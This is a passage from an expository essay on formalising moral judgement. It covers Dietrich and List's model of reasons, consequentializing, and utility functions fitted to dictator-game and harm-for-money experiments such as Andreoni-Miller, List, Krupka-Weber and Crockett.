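A moral theory then has two parts. The relevance function *N* says which properties matter in each context, and the weighing relation says which sets of properties outweigh which others. Let *N*(*x*, *K*) be the set of relevant properties that option *x* has in context *K*, and write S ⊵ S′ if the set S outweighs or ties with the set S′. Then

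*R*(*K*) = {*x* in [*K*] : *N*(*x*, *K*) ⊵ *N*(*y*, *K*) for every *y* in [*K*]}

In words, an option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh or tie with those of every available option. For a utilitarian, the only relevant properties are amounts of total welfare, and a larger amount outweighs a smaller one.

The cake needs one relational property. Let B be the property of being the biggest slice on offer, let B be the only property that matters in any context, and let having no relevant properties, written ∅, outweigh having B:

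| Slices on offer | Big | Medium | Small | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big, medium and small | {B} | ∅ | ∅ | Medium or small |
| Medium and small | Not on offer | {B} | ∅ | Small |

The weighing relation is the same in both rows. The verdict on the medium slice changes because the slice acquires B when the big slice is no longer available. Dietrich and List use the property of being polite instead. B has the advantage that a guest can check it by measuring the slices, whereas a guest who doesn't already know which slice to take might not know which one is polite either.

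### Two ways of depending on context

Dietrich and List distinguish two kinds of dependence on context. A theory is context-related if the properties that matter include relational or context properties, and context-variant if different properties matter in different contexts. The rule about cake is context-related but not context-variant, because B matters in every context. A theory on which local customs decide whether welfare or rights matter is context-variant, even if welfare and rights are option properties.

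We can often exchange one kind of dependence for the other. Ethical egoism, the view that each person should do what is best for herself, is an example. We could say that Anna's welfare matters when Anna is choosing and Ben's when Ben is choosing, which makes the theory context-variant. Or we could say that one relational property, the welfare of whoever is choosing, always matters, which gives the same verdicts. Dietrich and List prove that any context-variant theory in their framework has a counterpart that gives the same verdicts and in which the same properties matter in every context, although these may have to include relational or context properties. So a particularist's verdicts alone can't show that different things matter in different cases, as she claims.

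In the cake example, the exchange can be made in the other direction. Being the medium slice could matter only when the big slice is gone, and being the big slice could matter only when it is there. But this would need a new clause for every possible selection of slices, whereas B covers them all.

The weights can also vary from one context to another. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, parents should promote the welfare of all children but count their own child's welfare twice. Alf is Alfie's father and Bert is Bertie's. If one option gives Alfie 5 units of welfare and the other gives Bertie 8, Alf should help Alfie, since 2 × 5 is more than 8, and Bert should help Bertie, since 2 × 8 is more than 5. The weights depend on who is choosing if the relevant properties are Alfie's welfare and Bertie's welfare, but they are always 2 and 1 if the properties are the welfare of one's own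 child and the welfare of the other child.

Dietrich and List also use the framework to define atomism and holism exactly. They call a theory atomistic if its weighing relation is separable, meaning that adding the same further properties to two sets never changes which one outweighs the other. Otherwise, the theory is holistic. The additive model, in which each property has a number and the set with the larger sum outweighs the other, is a special case of an atomistic theory.

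We can model Anna's promise to Ben with either a holistic or an atomistic theory. Let P be the property that an option keeps a promise, and T the property of the context that someone extorted the promise with a threat. If there was no threat, {P} outweighs ∅, so Anna must pay. If there was a threat, {P, T} only ties with {T}, so she may pay or not. Adding T to both sides changes the ranking, so the theory is holistic. But if we replace P with the property of keeping a freely given promise, the theory is atomistic and gives the same verdicts. We could also keep P but treat it as irrelevant in contexts where there was a threat. The theory is then atomistic and context-variant, and its relevance function plays the same role as an exclusion in Horty's default logic. Dietrich and List accept that the distinction between atomism and holism makes sense only once we have settled what counts as a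 single property.

Their holism is also broader than Dancy's. If keeping a promise usually matters more than giving someone pleasure, but matters less in an emergency, the weighing relation is not separable, even though both considerations always count in favour of an act.

### One life and billions of slight impairments

A harder test for the framework is a set of verdicts that seem to go round in a circle. Dietrich and List take an example from Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, a discussion of the philosopher Larry Temkin's work. There are three options:

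- *terminal*: cure one young person of a terminal illness;
- *considerable*: save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment;
- *slight*: save several billion people from a very slight impairment.

Suppose these produce 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 units of welfare. In a choice between *terminal* and *considerable*, it seems right to help the 10,000, and between *considerable* and *slight*, it seems right to help the billions. But between *terminal* and *slight*, it seems wrong to let someone die to spare other people something so minor, however many there are.

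If these verdicts show which option is better, then *slight* is better than *considerable*, *considerable* is better than *terminal*, and *terminal* is better than *slight*. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) contrasts the Internal Aspects View, on which the goodness of an outcome depends only on the outcome itself, with the Essentially Comparative View, on which it can also depend on what one compares the outcome with. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book, Temkin thinks we might have to give up the principle that "better than" is transitive. By that principle, *slight* must be better than *terminal* if *slight* is better than *considerable* and *considerable* is better than *terminal*.

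Dietrich and List keep transitivity by adding a relational property. An option is disrespectful if some other available option would spare one person a loss very much greater than any loss it would impose on anyone else. They suppose that *slight* is disrespectful when *terminal* is available, and that nothing else ever is. Their weighing relation puts all options that aren't disrespectful above all those that are, and within each group it puts more welfare above less. The verdicts are then:

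| Available options | Relevant properties | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| *terminal*, *considerable* | 5,000; 10,000 | *considerable* |
| *considerable*, *slight* | 10,000; 15,000 | *slight* |
| *terminal*, *slight* | 5,000; 15,000 and disrespectful | *terminal* |
| All three | 5,000; 10,000; 15,000 and disrespectful | *considerable* |

The three verdicts about pairs still form a circle, but the weighing relation does not, because it ranks sets of properties and *slight* has a different set when someone's life is at stake. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, also denies that transitivity is in danger. How good a fine meal is might depend partly on which other meals were possible, but "better than" could still be transitive.

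Dietrich and List discuss only the pairs, but the choice among all three options, in the last row of the table, is a good test of their solution. If the circle were real, each option would lose to one of the others, and their rule would permit none of them. Another rule they describe, which permits the options that defeat or tie with the most alternatives, would permit all three. With the property of disrespect, only *considerable* is permissible. This seems the most sensible of the three answers, because someone has to get help and the 10,000 have a strong claim to it.

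But the answer has an odd consequence. If we can help only the 10,000 or the billions, we should help the billions. If we then learn that we could instead save a dying person, we should switch to the 10,000, and she dies anyway. A defender could say that curing slight impairments while she dies insults her in a way that helping the 10,000 does not, but it is still strange for the billions to lose their treatment because of someone who gains nothing from it. The definition of disrespect also relies on the words "very much greater", and anyone building a working model would have to specify how much that is.

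### If any property can count

The property of disrespect removes the circle, which raises the suspicion that a suitable property could remove any difficulty. Dietrich and List prove that a rightness function fits their framework exactly when it meets the following condition. An option *x* must be permissible in a context if, for each option *y* available there, there is some context in which an option with exactly *x*'s properties is permissible and an option with exactly *y*'s properties is available. This second context can be different for each *y*.

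How much this condition rules out depends on which properties we admit. If we admit only the sizes of the slices, the cake example fails the condition. The medium slice is permissible in the presence of the small one when all three are on offer, so it would also have to be permissible when only those two are left, and it isn't. If we also admit B, the example passes, because the medium slice has B when only two slices are left but not when all three are on offer, and no slice with B is ever permissible when a smaller one is available.

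Suppose we admit every property, including being the medium slice at this party, tonight, with only the small one left. Only one option in one context has that property, so a verdict about this case can't conflict with a verdict about any other. We can then represent any set of verdicts by saying that the properties of the permissible options outweigh those of the others. Dietrich and List prove this and admit that such a representation explains nothing. It amounts to the earlier table of complete descriptions and verdicts. The theorem is therefore informative about a morality only if someone first restricts which properties are admissible.

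Dietrich and List say that we must commit, at least provisionally, to a view about which properties could matter, and they suggest that the admissible ones might be natural, simple or salient to human beings. None of these criteria is obviously moral. Skin colour is very salient to some people and extremely simple to describe, but it doesn't follow that it could justify treating someone worse. And the framework needs the property of disrespect, which is neither simple nor particularly natural.

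Schwarz raises a related objection in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only cup colour matters predicts her preference perfectly. Schwarz thinks Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes taste the relevant property. They could say that a property is relevant if it is a reason for the preference, but then the framework would take reasons for granted and couldn't explain what they are.

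In this example, serving the coffee in a blue cup would be an easy way to find out. Testing more cases can expose a bad choice of properties, as long as the admissible properties stay fixed during the test. If the makers of a model may add a property after every failure, no case can count against it. It is reasonable to demand that a property introduced for one case also give plausible verdicts in cases it wasn't designed for. B meets this demand, since it also explains why a guest shouldn't take the biggest potato. Disrespect might too, if it gave good answers about hospital budgets and road safety.

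This demand makes it harder to invent properties as needed, but someone still has to make a moral judgement about which verdicts are plausible. Particularists such as Little would object to fixing the list at all, since they think any feature could matter in the right context. But they needn't reject the framework, because it doesn't require the relevance function or the weighing relation to have a finite description. A theory could therefore fit the framework and still not be codifiable.

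### Ranking outcomes

Moral philosophers have long argued over a similar way of redescribing options. Consequentialism holds that an act is right if no available act has a better outcome. This seems to conflict with ordinary morality, which holds that breaking a promise can be wrong even when it has the best outcome. A consequentialist can reply that a broken promise is itself a bad part of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that to "consequentialize" a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts as the theory does, or nearly the same. Philosophers have mostly done this hoping to keep consequentialism while avoiding most or all of utilitarianism's counterintuitive implications.

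If this worked for every theory, consequentialism would be compatible with any moral verdict at all. Brown shows that it doesn't. He takes an outcome to be the whole world that would result from an act, and asks when a theory's verdicts fit a single ranking of worlds that is complete and transitive. He proves that they do if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: the same outcomes are permissible whoever is choosing between them.
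- No moral dilemmas: at least one available option is always permissible.
- Dominance: if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, then *y* is never right when *x* is available.

The idea that rights limit what each of us may do violates agent neutrality. Suppose that only Anna violates somebody's rights in one world, and only Ben does in another. If Anna and Ben must each avoid violating rights, each must choose the world in which the other violates them, so they cannot both follow the same ranking of the two worlds. A theory with several absolute prohibitions can violate the condition about dilemmas, because someone may be unable to obey them all.

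The cake example violates dominance. When only the small and medium slices are left, taking the small one is right and taking the medium one is wrong, but taking the medium one is right when the big one is there too. A theory on which an act need only be good enough also violates dominance. Brown's version permits any option with at least 0.8 times as much welfare as each alternative. If three options have 100, 80 and 120 units, the threshold is 96, so the option with 100 is right and the one with 80 is wrong. If the third option has 60 units instead, the threshold falls to 80, so the first two are both right.

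A consequentialist could answer that outcomes are better or worse relative to the person choosing. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* explains that, on this approach, an absolute ban on lying becomes roughly the claim that each person should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. But if one lie is already infinitely bad, two can't be any worse. Brown objects more generally that such theories no longer give everybody a single good to maximise. Nobody ever has to choose between an outcome as ranked for Anna and an outcome as ranked for Ben, so we could change how the two compare without changing any verdict, and many different rankings would fit the verdicts equally well. Consequentialists who are content with a separate ranking for each person can accept this point, so it has force only against those who insist on a single ranking.

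Brown thinks these limits are good news for consequentialism, because they show that it has some content. They are only a small obstacle to a formal model. If *W*(*x*) is the welfare that option *x* produces, the theory about being good enough permits *x* whenever *W*(*x*) ≥ 0.8 × *W*(*y*) for every available *y*. This rule is a short formula, even though no complete ranking of outcomes reproduces its verdicts.

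## Utility functions fitted to giving

Even if no single scale fits morality, one might fit the choices people actually make, and economists have looked for one in the dictator game. One person, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would keep it all. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) review this research in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* and report that many people give something, and that the most common gifts are nothing and half. Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues analysed the choices of more than 3,500 dictators, all of whom had correctly said which choice would earn them the most. They still gave 31 per cent on average, so misunderstanding the rules is not the only reason people give.

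A utility function can represent generosity by assigning a high number to outcomes in which the stranger does well. But it can represent Anna's choices only if they are consistent. If she ranks one division of the money above another in one decision, she can't act on the opposite ranking in the next.

### A test of consistency

Economists check this with the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If Anna chooses one outcome when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other would have left her with money to spare, she reveals that she likes the first more, since she could have used that money to improve on the other. Under GARP, if a chain of choices ranks X at least as high as Y, Anna must not choose Y when she could have had X with money to spare.

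Here are two decisions that break the rule. In budget A, Anna divides 100 tokens, each worth 1 point to whoever gets it. She keeps 20 and gives 80, so she ends up with 20 points and the stranger with 80, written (20, 80). In budget B, she divides 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if she keeps it and 3 points if she gives it away. She keeps 50 and gives 10, which gives (50, 30).

| Budget | She chose | She could have had | Cost of that outcome in tokens | Tokens to spare |
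|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 tokens | (20, 80) | (50, 30) | 50 + 30 = 80 | 20 |
| B: 60 tokens | (50, 30) | (20, 80) | 20 + 80/3 ≈ 46.7 | 13.3 |

With the spare tokens in budget A, she could have had (60, 40), which is better for both people than (50, 30). With the spare tokens in budget B, she could have had (30, 90), which is better for both than (20, 80). So if *u* is her utility function, and she prefers both people to have more,

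*u*(20, 80) ≥ *u*(60, 40) > *u*(50, 30) ≥ *u*(30, 90) > *u*(20, 80)

No number is greater than itself, so no such function exists. A utility function could fit either decision on its own. If she had kept 20 tokens in budget B as well, giving the stranger 120 points, a utility function that puts a lot of weight on the stranger's points would fit both choices.

Conversely, if someone's choices from budgets like these satisfy GARP, some well-behaved utility function fits all of them. A well-behaved function favours outcomes in which both people get more, and never ranks a compromise between two outcomes below both of them. GARP therefore tests whether such a function exists, but the function may be too complicated to write in a line or two.

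### Formulas for generosity

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) ran this test on 176 volunteers from economics courses. Each student divided tokens with another student under eight or eleven different budgets. The budgets ranged from 40 to 100 tokens, and a token could be worth 1 to 4 points to either student. The experimenters then picked one of the decisions at random and carried it out, paying ten cents a point. When a token was worth the same to both people, the students gave away 23 per cent on average, much as in earlier experiments.

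Eighteen of the 176 subjects broke a consistency rule at least once, so 90 per cent were strictly consistent. For 14 of the 18, an arbitrarily small change to their choices would have removed the violation, and a fifteenth came close. Andreoni and Miller report that over 98 per cent of their subjects were consistent with maximising a utility function because only the remaining three had serious violations.

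Either figure would mean little if the test were easy to pass, so Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. With eight budgets, 78 per cent of them violated the rules, and with eleven, 95 per cent did. The simulation counted every violation, however slight, so these rates should be compared with the students' 10 per cent, which is still far lower.

Many of the students also followed very short formulas. Let *s* be the dictator's own payoff and *o* the other person's:

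- 23 per cent were perfectly selfish: *u* = *s*.
- 14 per cent always made the two payoffs equal: *u* = min(*s*, *o*), the smaller of the two.
- 6 per cent gave each token to whoever would get more from it: *u* = *s* + *o*.

For the remaining 57 per cent, Andreoni and Miller used a more flexible formula that economists often apply to consumer goods:

*u* = [*a* *s*^ρ + (1 − *a*) *o*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter *a* is the weight on one's own payoff, and ρ controls how readily a person trades one payoff for the other. With ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and as ρ becomes very negative it approaches the smaller of the two payoffs. Andreoni and Miller sorted these students by which of the three exact types they most resembled, and estimated one pair of parameters for each group. The last two columns below show the share of tokens kept under the fitted formulas.

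| Group | *a* | ρ | Kept if a given token is worth 1 | Kept if a given token is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly selfish | 0.758 | 0.621 | 95% | 77% |
| Nearly equalising | 0.654 | −0.350 | 62% | 68% |
| Nearly total-maximising | 0.576 | 0.669 | 72% | 22% |

When giving becomes cheaper, the nearly equalising students keep more tokens, because they can bring the other person close to their own level by giving fewer. The nearly total-maximising students keep fewer. An average over the whole class would have hidden this difference, and Andreoni and Miller stress that people do not all follow the same notion of fairness.

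Other short formulas take some account of circumstances. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin gave the other person's payoff one weight when the chooser is ahead and another when she is behind. According to Capraro and colleagues, this formula was consistent with 97 per cent of the choices in Charness and Rabin's experiments as long as both weights were positive, while pure self-interest explained 68 per cent. But a formula that permits a range of weights can fit people's choices more easily than one that permits only a single choice.

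Andreoni and Miller also used their fitted formulas to predict the results of other experiments. One was their own earlier experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. People cooperated 20 per cent of the time, and the formulas predict between 6 and 22 per cent. The formulas also come close to the average gifts in several other dictator games. Andreoni and Miller left out two prominent studies in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, and in which people gave only 9 and 15 per cent. The extra secrecy didn't change anyone's payoff, so these results already suggested that a function of payoffs alone would not be enough. Andreoni and Miller expected this, and suggested that preferences might be consistent within each setting but shift from one to another.

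In a large 2018 experiment, Jonathan Chapman and colleagues compared eight standard measures of how people treat others and found that they fell into three almost unrelated clusters: altruism, punishment and dislike of inequality. Capraro and colleagues report Chapman's conclusion that no preferences over payoffs alone are consistent with this pattern. Even with a function that gave each cluster its own weight, a student's generosity with tokens would tell us very little about whether she would pay to punish a cheat.

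### Letting the dictator take

The budgets in these experiments let people give money but not take it. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, the economist John List (2007), who is not the List who wrote with Dietrich, added the option to take. In his standard version, both students had $5 and the dictator had another $5, any part of which she could give away. In a second version, she could also take $1 from the other student, and in a third she could take up to $5. The fourth version had the same options as the third, but both students had first earned their money by spending half an hour on a charity's mailing. Each student took part in only one version.

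| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average gift | Median gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $1.00 |
| Could take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $0 |
| Could take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | −$4.50 |
| Could take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $0 |

If Anna would give $2 in the first version, she prefers (8, 7) to (10, 5), the outcome of giving nothing. The second version keeps these outcomes and adds (11, 4). If she likes (11, 4) best, she can take the dollar without contradicting herself. But if she switches to giving nothing, no utility function over outcomes can fit both choices, because she would be choosing (10, 5) when (8, 7) is still available.

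If she has a well-behaved utility function, she won't take the dollar either. The outcome (10, 5) lies between (8, 7) and (11, 4), so she can't rank it below both. If she prefers (8, 7) to (10, 5), she must like (11, 4) no better than (10, 5), and she should go on giving. On this assumption, the option to take should have made no difference to the proportion of givers, but the proportion fell from 71 to 35 and then to 10 per cent. List found each fall statistically significant.

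List's results are less decisive against utility functions in general. Capraro and colleagues put the share who took the dollar in the second version at 20 per cent, which leaves about 45 per cent who gave exactly nothing, compared with 29 per cent in the first version. This share could not have risen if everybody had a fixed ranking, but with only 24 and 46 dictators in the two versions, the rise could be due to chance. Other experiments make chance a less likely explanation. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that an option to take could reverse people's generosity. In the treatment most like List's, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues later found a similar result.

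The available payoffs were the same in List's last two versions. Over half the dictators took money in the third version. In the last, where both students had worked for the money, only 28 per cent took any and two-thirds neither gave nor took. A utility function whose only inputs are the final payoffs must predict the same choices in both versions. This comparison doesn't depend on any assumption about compromises.

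Jason Dana and colleagues found a contradiction within a single decision. They offered dictators in a $10 game the chance to leave with $9, in which case the stranger got nothing and never heard about the game. Some accepted, although keeping $10 would have been better for themselves, and keeping $9 and giving away $1 would have been better for the stranger.

Bardsley thinks the evidence favours treating generosity in these games as an artefact of the experiment. When an experimenter hands a student money and asks how much she would like to pass on, she may well think she is supposed to pass on some. If she can also take money from the other player, she may think the experiment is about something else. List gives a related explanation based on social norms. Giving nothing looks mean when it is the meanest thing Anna can do, but restrained when she could have taken $5. She is like Sen's dinner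 guest, whose choice of cake depends on the other slices. List also points out that students who send cash to anonymous strangers in a laboratory hardly ever do so outside it. But some dictators held back even when they could take everything, so not all of them were simply selfish.

### The same payoffs in other words

Unlike the experiments that added options to take, some experiments change only the wording. In the trade-off game, one person chooses between two ways of paying herself and two others. One makes the payoffs equal and the other makes the total larger, for example 10 points each or 10, 10 and 20. Capraro and David Rand found that more people chose the larger total when the instructions called it "more generous" and the equal division "less generous". More people chose the equal division when the instructions called it "more fair".

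Capraro and Andrea Vanzo found that morally loaded words also affect giving in the dictator game, and that people's opinions about which act was morally right changed accordingly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues found that people refused more often when the instructions described refusal as "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they described the same act as "reducing the proposer's payoff". People also seem to expect such effects. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment in which recipients chose the instructions that dictators would read, and many picked wording likely to earn them more.

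Not every change of wording or presentation affects how much people give. Some experimenters found that dictators leave a stranger with more money when they take from her rather than give to her, but at least four other studies found no difference. Capraro and colleagues think the evidence is much clearer for words that raise moral concerns.

These effects don't depend on the shape of the utility function. If two descriptions of a choice offer exactly the same payoffs, any function of payoffs gives them exactly the same numbers. Adding parameters for envy, guilt about being ahead or concern for the total doesn't help, as long as the function calculates all of these from the payoffs. To distinguish the two descriptions, it needs another input. (Whether the people who respond to the wording are making a mistake or noticing something of moral importance is a separate question.)

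### Measuring what is appropriate

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, add one further input, how socially appropriate an act is. Their formula for the utility of an act *a* is

*u*(*a*) = β*m*(*a*) + γ*N*(*a*)

where *m*(*a*) is the money the dictator ends up with and *N*(*a*) is a rating of the act from −1, very inappropriate, to 1, very appropriate. The parameters β and γ say how much people care about each.

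The ratings came from 199 people who read a description of the game but never played it. They rated every possible act on a four-point scale, and Krupka and Weber paid them extra if a randomly picked rating matched the one most people in the session had given. This gave the raters a reason to report what they thought others would regard as appropriate rather than any unusual opinions of their own.

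Krupka and Weber compared two versions of a $10 game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing. In the "bully" version, each starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven outcomes, from the dictator ending up with all $10 to ending up with nothing. But the raters judged it worse for the dictator to end up with $8 by taking $3 (an average rating of −0.67) than by giving $2 (−0.44). They rated an equal split highly in both the bully version (0.93) and the standard one (0.87).

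From these ratings, Krupka and Weber predicted that more dictators would split the money equally in the bully version, and that among those who kept more than half, a larger share would keep everything. 106 other students then played one of the two versions for real money. Excluding the few who gave more than half, 37 per cent split the money equally in the bully version, compared with 17 per cent in the standard one. Among those who kept more than half, 52 per cent kept everything in the bully version, compared with 40 per cent in the standard one.

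The best-fitting parameters were β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. In the standard version, the formula then gives

- keeping everything: 0.656 × 10 + 1.858 × (−0.80) = 5.07
- splitting equally: 0.656 × 5 + 1.858 × 0.87 = 4.90

and in the bully version

- keeping everything: 0.656 × 10 + 1.858 × (−0.90) = 4.89
- splitting equally: 0.656 × 5 + 1.858 × 0.93 = 5.01

The better of these two options changes, although neither the payoffs nor the parameters do. Nobody expects people to follow such small differences exactly, so the model makes the probability of each act proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility. The ratings and parameters then imply the following percentages, which we can compare with what the students did:

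| The stranger ends up with | Standard, predicted | Standard, actual | Bully, predicted | Bully, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 31 | 24 | 30 |
| $1 to $4 | 48 | 46 | 40 | 28 |
| $5 | 19 | 15 | 27 | 33 |
| More than $5 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The model correctly predicts that small gifts become rarer and equal splits more common, while the share of people who leave the stranger with nothing hardly changes. But it underestimates the changes. The share of small gifts fell by 18 percentage points, and the model predicts about 8.

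Krupka and Weber estimated β and γ from these same students, so applying the estimates to other people was a harder test. Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Weber had run a game in which the dictator could leave with $10 instead of playing, without the stranger finding out. Raters gave leaving an average of −0.07, and playing but keeping the $10 an average of −0.82. With the parameters from the first experiment, leaving has a utility of 6.43 and playing but keeping everything has a utility of 5.04. Most of the dictators did leave, and the average gift fell by about half.

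The ratings also help to explain List's results. Giving nothing had an average rating of −0.75 in his standard version but only −0.26 when the dictator could have taken $1. The formula predicts the general pattern of his data, including the fall in equal splits, but it predicts too much fairness in games with $5 at stake. Krupka and Weber's parameters imply that people will give up $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate, and they found almost the same figure, $5.68, for the game in which dictators could leave. The figure for List's students was $2.67. That estimate is imprecise, and the difference in parameters was not statistically significant, but it would be surprising if people gave up the same amount to act appropriately whatever the stakes.

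### Utility over descriptions

Capraro, Halpern and Perc favour a more general solution, in which people have preferences over descriptions of what happens as well as payoffs. Adam Bjorndahl, Halpern and Rafael Pass formalised this idea. Their model starts with a language, which is a set of sentences that can be true or false. A situation is a complete and consistent description in that language, and the utility function assigns a number to each situation.

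In their example, a man wants to propose to his girlfriend, but only if it will be a surprise. The language needs two sentences, "he proposes" and "she expects him to propose", each of which can be true or false. His utility is 1 if he proposes and she doesn't expect it, or if he doesn't propose and she does expect it. Otherwise it is 0. No money changes hands, and his utility depends partly on what she expects. In a dictator game, the language could include both "Anna takes $5" and "Anna keeps $5", which could have different utilities even if the payoffs were the same.

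The language in which a person describes her options can also limit which of them she can value differently. Suppose a shopper's language for prices has only the ranges "$55 to $59.99" and "$60 to $64.99". She must put the same value on paying $59.98 as on paying $59.99, but she can put a very different value on paying $60. This fits sellers' habit of pricing things just below a round number. If we know her language in advance, we can also predict the price at which her behaviour will jump.

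Preferences over descriptions can account for every pattern in Capraro and colleagues' review. But we can't predict a particular choice from the fact that people care about descriptions without knowing how much each description matters. When Capraro and colleagues wrote the review in 2022, they knew of no econometric study that had measured how much behaviour such models explain. They suggested using sentiment analysis, in which software scores a text from −1 for very negative to 1 for very positive. If "steal" has a low score in millions of ordinary sentences, researchers could use that score to predict what dictators will do when the instructions call an act stealing.

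### Terms that predict and terms that restate

An added term can make a formula fit better without making it more informative. Suppose we replace Krupka and Weber's ratings with a "moral value" for each act in each version of the game, and choose the values after seeing what people did. If 15 per cent of dictators split the money equally, we can pick a moral value for equal splits that makes the formula produce exactly 15 per cent, and then do the same for every other act. The formula would fit perfectly, but it would have fitted equally well if the dictators had done the reverse. Each version has eleven acts, whose percentages must add up to 100, so the formula needs ten freely chosen numbers for each version, or 20 in total. It only restates the results, as Dietrich and List's theory does when every property is admitted.

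Krupka and Weber's formula has only two free parameters, because the raters had fixed everything else without knowing what any of the dictators would choose. If the raters had seen nothing wrong with taking, the model would have predicted no difference between the two versions, and the experiment would have counted against it. Researchers could also test the formula against the studies that found no difference between giving and taking, by asking people from the same populations to rate the acts. If they rated giving and taking alike, the formula would have predicted the result, and if they didn't, the result would count against it.

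Krupka and Weber argue that raters don't only report what they expect most people to do, because nearly everyone rates an equal split as very appropriate, although most dictators don't choose it. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found that ratings were stable across dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game. This makes it less likely that dictators adjust their view of what is appropriate to suit their interests. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, applied the method to tipping and punctuality, where customs differ between countries. In Krupka and Weber's account of an earlier version of that work, students from abroad gave different ratings when they were trying to match Americans than when they were trying to match people from home.

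Researchers can also measure how much a person cares about norms separately from how much they give. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov had people guide a stick figure across a screen past five traffic lights. Waiting for each light to turn green cost them money, and the only reason to wait was that the rules required it. The people who waited longer also gave more in the dictator game. The traffic lights have nothing to do with generosity, so it is hard to see the waiting times as a redescription of the giving.

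Other models in Capraro and colleagues' review seem less able to predict behaviour. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton made utility depend on a person's identity, which includes ideas about how someone like her should behave. Capraro and colleagues note that this model is consistent with all the patterns they discuss if we assume that identity includes a tendency to follow norms. But the explanation then comes entirely from that assumption, and we would still have to find out which norms people follow in each game.

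Shared norms may also be the wrong thing to measure. Capraro and colleagues imagine a vegan who can buy a steak for $5 or a vegan meal for $10. If she knows that most people see nothing wrong with the steak, a formula based on money and social appropriateness predicts that she will buy it. Capraro and Perc therefore replace the shared rating with the person's own view of what is right. In one experiment on contributing to a common fund, people's own views predicted their behaviour better than social norms did. A person's own view is also closer to what philosophers mean by a moral judgement. But it is easier to bias, since someone who has just kept all the money may decide that keeping it was fine. Experimenters would do better to ask people for their views before they know that they will have to choose.

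All these methods need a new survey for each new situation. Krupka and Weber's formula predicts choices from money and ratings, but it doesn't explain why taking $3 is worse than giving $2, or what raters would think if the stranger were a thief. People supply those answers by judgement. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov later tried to calculate appropriateness directly from the payoffs. On their account, the best outcome leaves the smallest total gap between what each person gets and could have got. This would make the surveys unnecessary. It also implies that an outcome that is better for everyone is always more appropriate, but some people tell the truth even when a lie would benefit both sides, and changing a label in the trade-off game can lead people to prefer equal payoffs that leave someone worse off and nobody better off.

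## Weights fitted to choices about harm

In a dictator game, the worst that can happen to the stranger is that she goes home with less money. Other experimenters have offered people money to hurt someone. In the experiments that Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018) review in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, a person called the decider chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which brings more money and more electric shocks than the other. The decider always gets the money. The shocks go to the decider in some decisions and to an anonymous stranger in others. The simplest formula for the value of the more harmful option is

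V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ, the decider's aversion to harm, is a parameter between 0 and 1. This is an additive model with two features and no interaction. The decider should take the harmful option if V is positive. Suppose it brings 15 more units of money and 5 more shocks:

- With κ = 0.2, V = 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 5 = 11, so she accepts.
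- With κ = 0.8, V = 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 5 = −1, so she refuses.

Dividing κ by 1 − κ gives the least money a person would accept for each extra shock. This is 4 units for someone with κ = 0.8, more than the 3 this offer pays, and a quarter of a unit for someone with κ = 0.2.

Like Krupka and Weber, the modellers turn V into a probability. The chance of choosing the harmful option is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−βV)), where a higher β means that the person follows V more strictly. With β = 1, a person is almost certain to choose the harmful option when V is 11, and still has a 27 per cent chance of choosing it when V is −1.

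### The price of a shock

*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) reports two of these experiments, run in London with 89 and 86 volunteers. The researchers first adjusted the shocks so that each volunteer found them mildly painful but tolerable. Each decider then made 172 decisions in private, knowing that a computer would pick one at random and carry it out. In half of the decisions she had to press a key to get the more harmful option, and in the other half she got it by doing nothing.

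The fuller formula that they fitted has another parameter, λ, for loss aversion. It values a switch away from the default option, and it multiplies anything that gets worse (less money or more shocks) by λ. Suppose Anna has κ = 0.7 and λ = 2, and faces the same 15 units of money and 5 shocks:

- If the milder option is the default, switching is worth 0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 2 × 5 = −2.5, so she keeps the milder option.
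- If the harmful option is the default, switching is worth −0.3 × 2 × 15 + 0.7 × 5 = −5.5, so she keeps the harmful option.

A utility function over outcomes alone cannot explain both choices, because the outcomes are the same in both and neither choice is a tie. The fuller formula can explain them because it also takes the default as an input.

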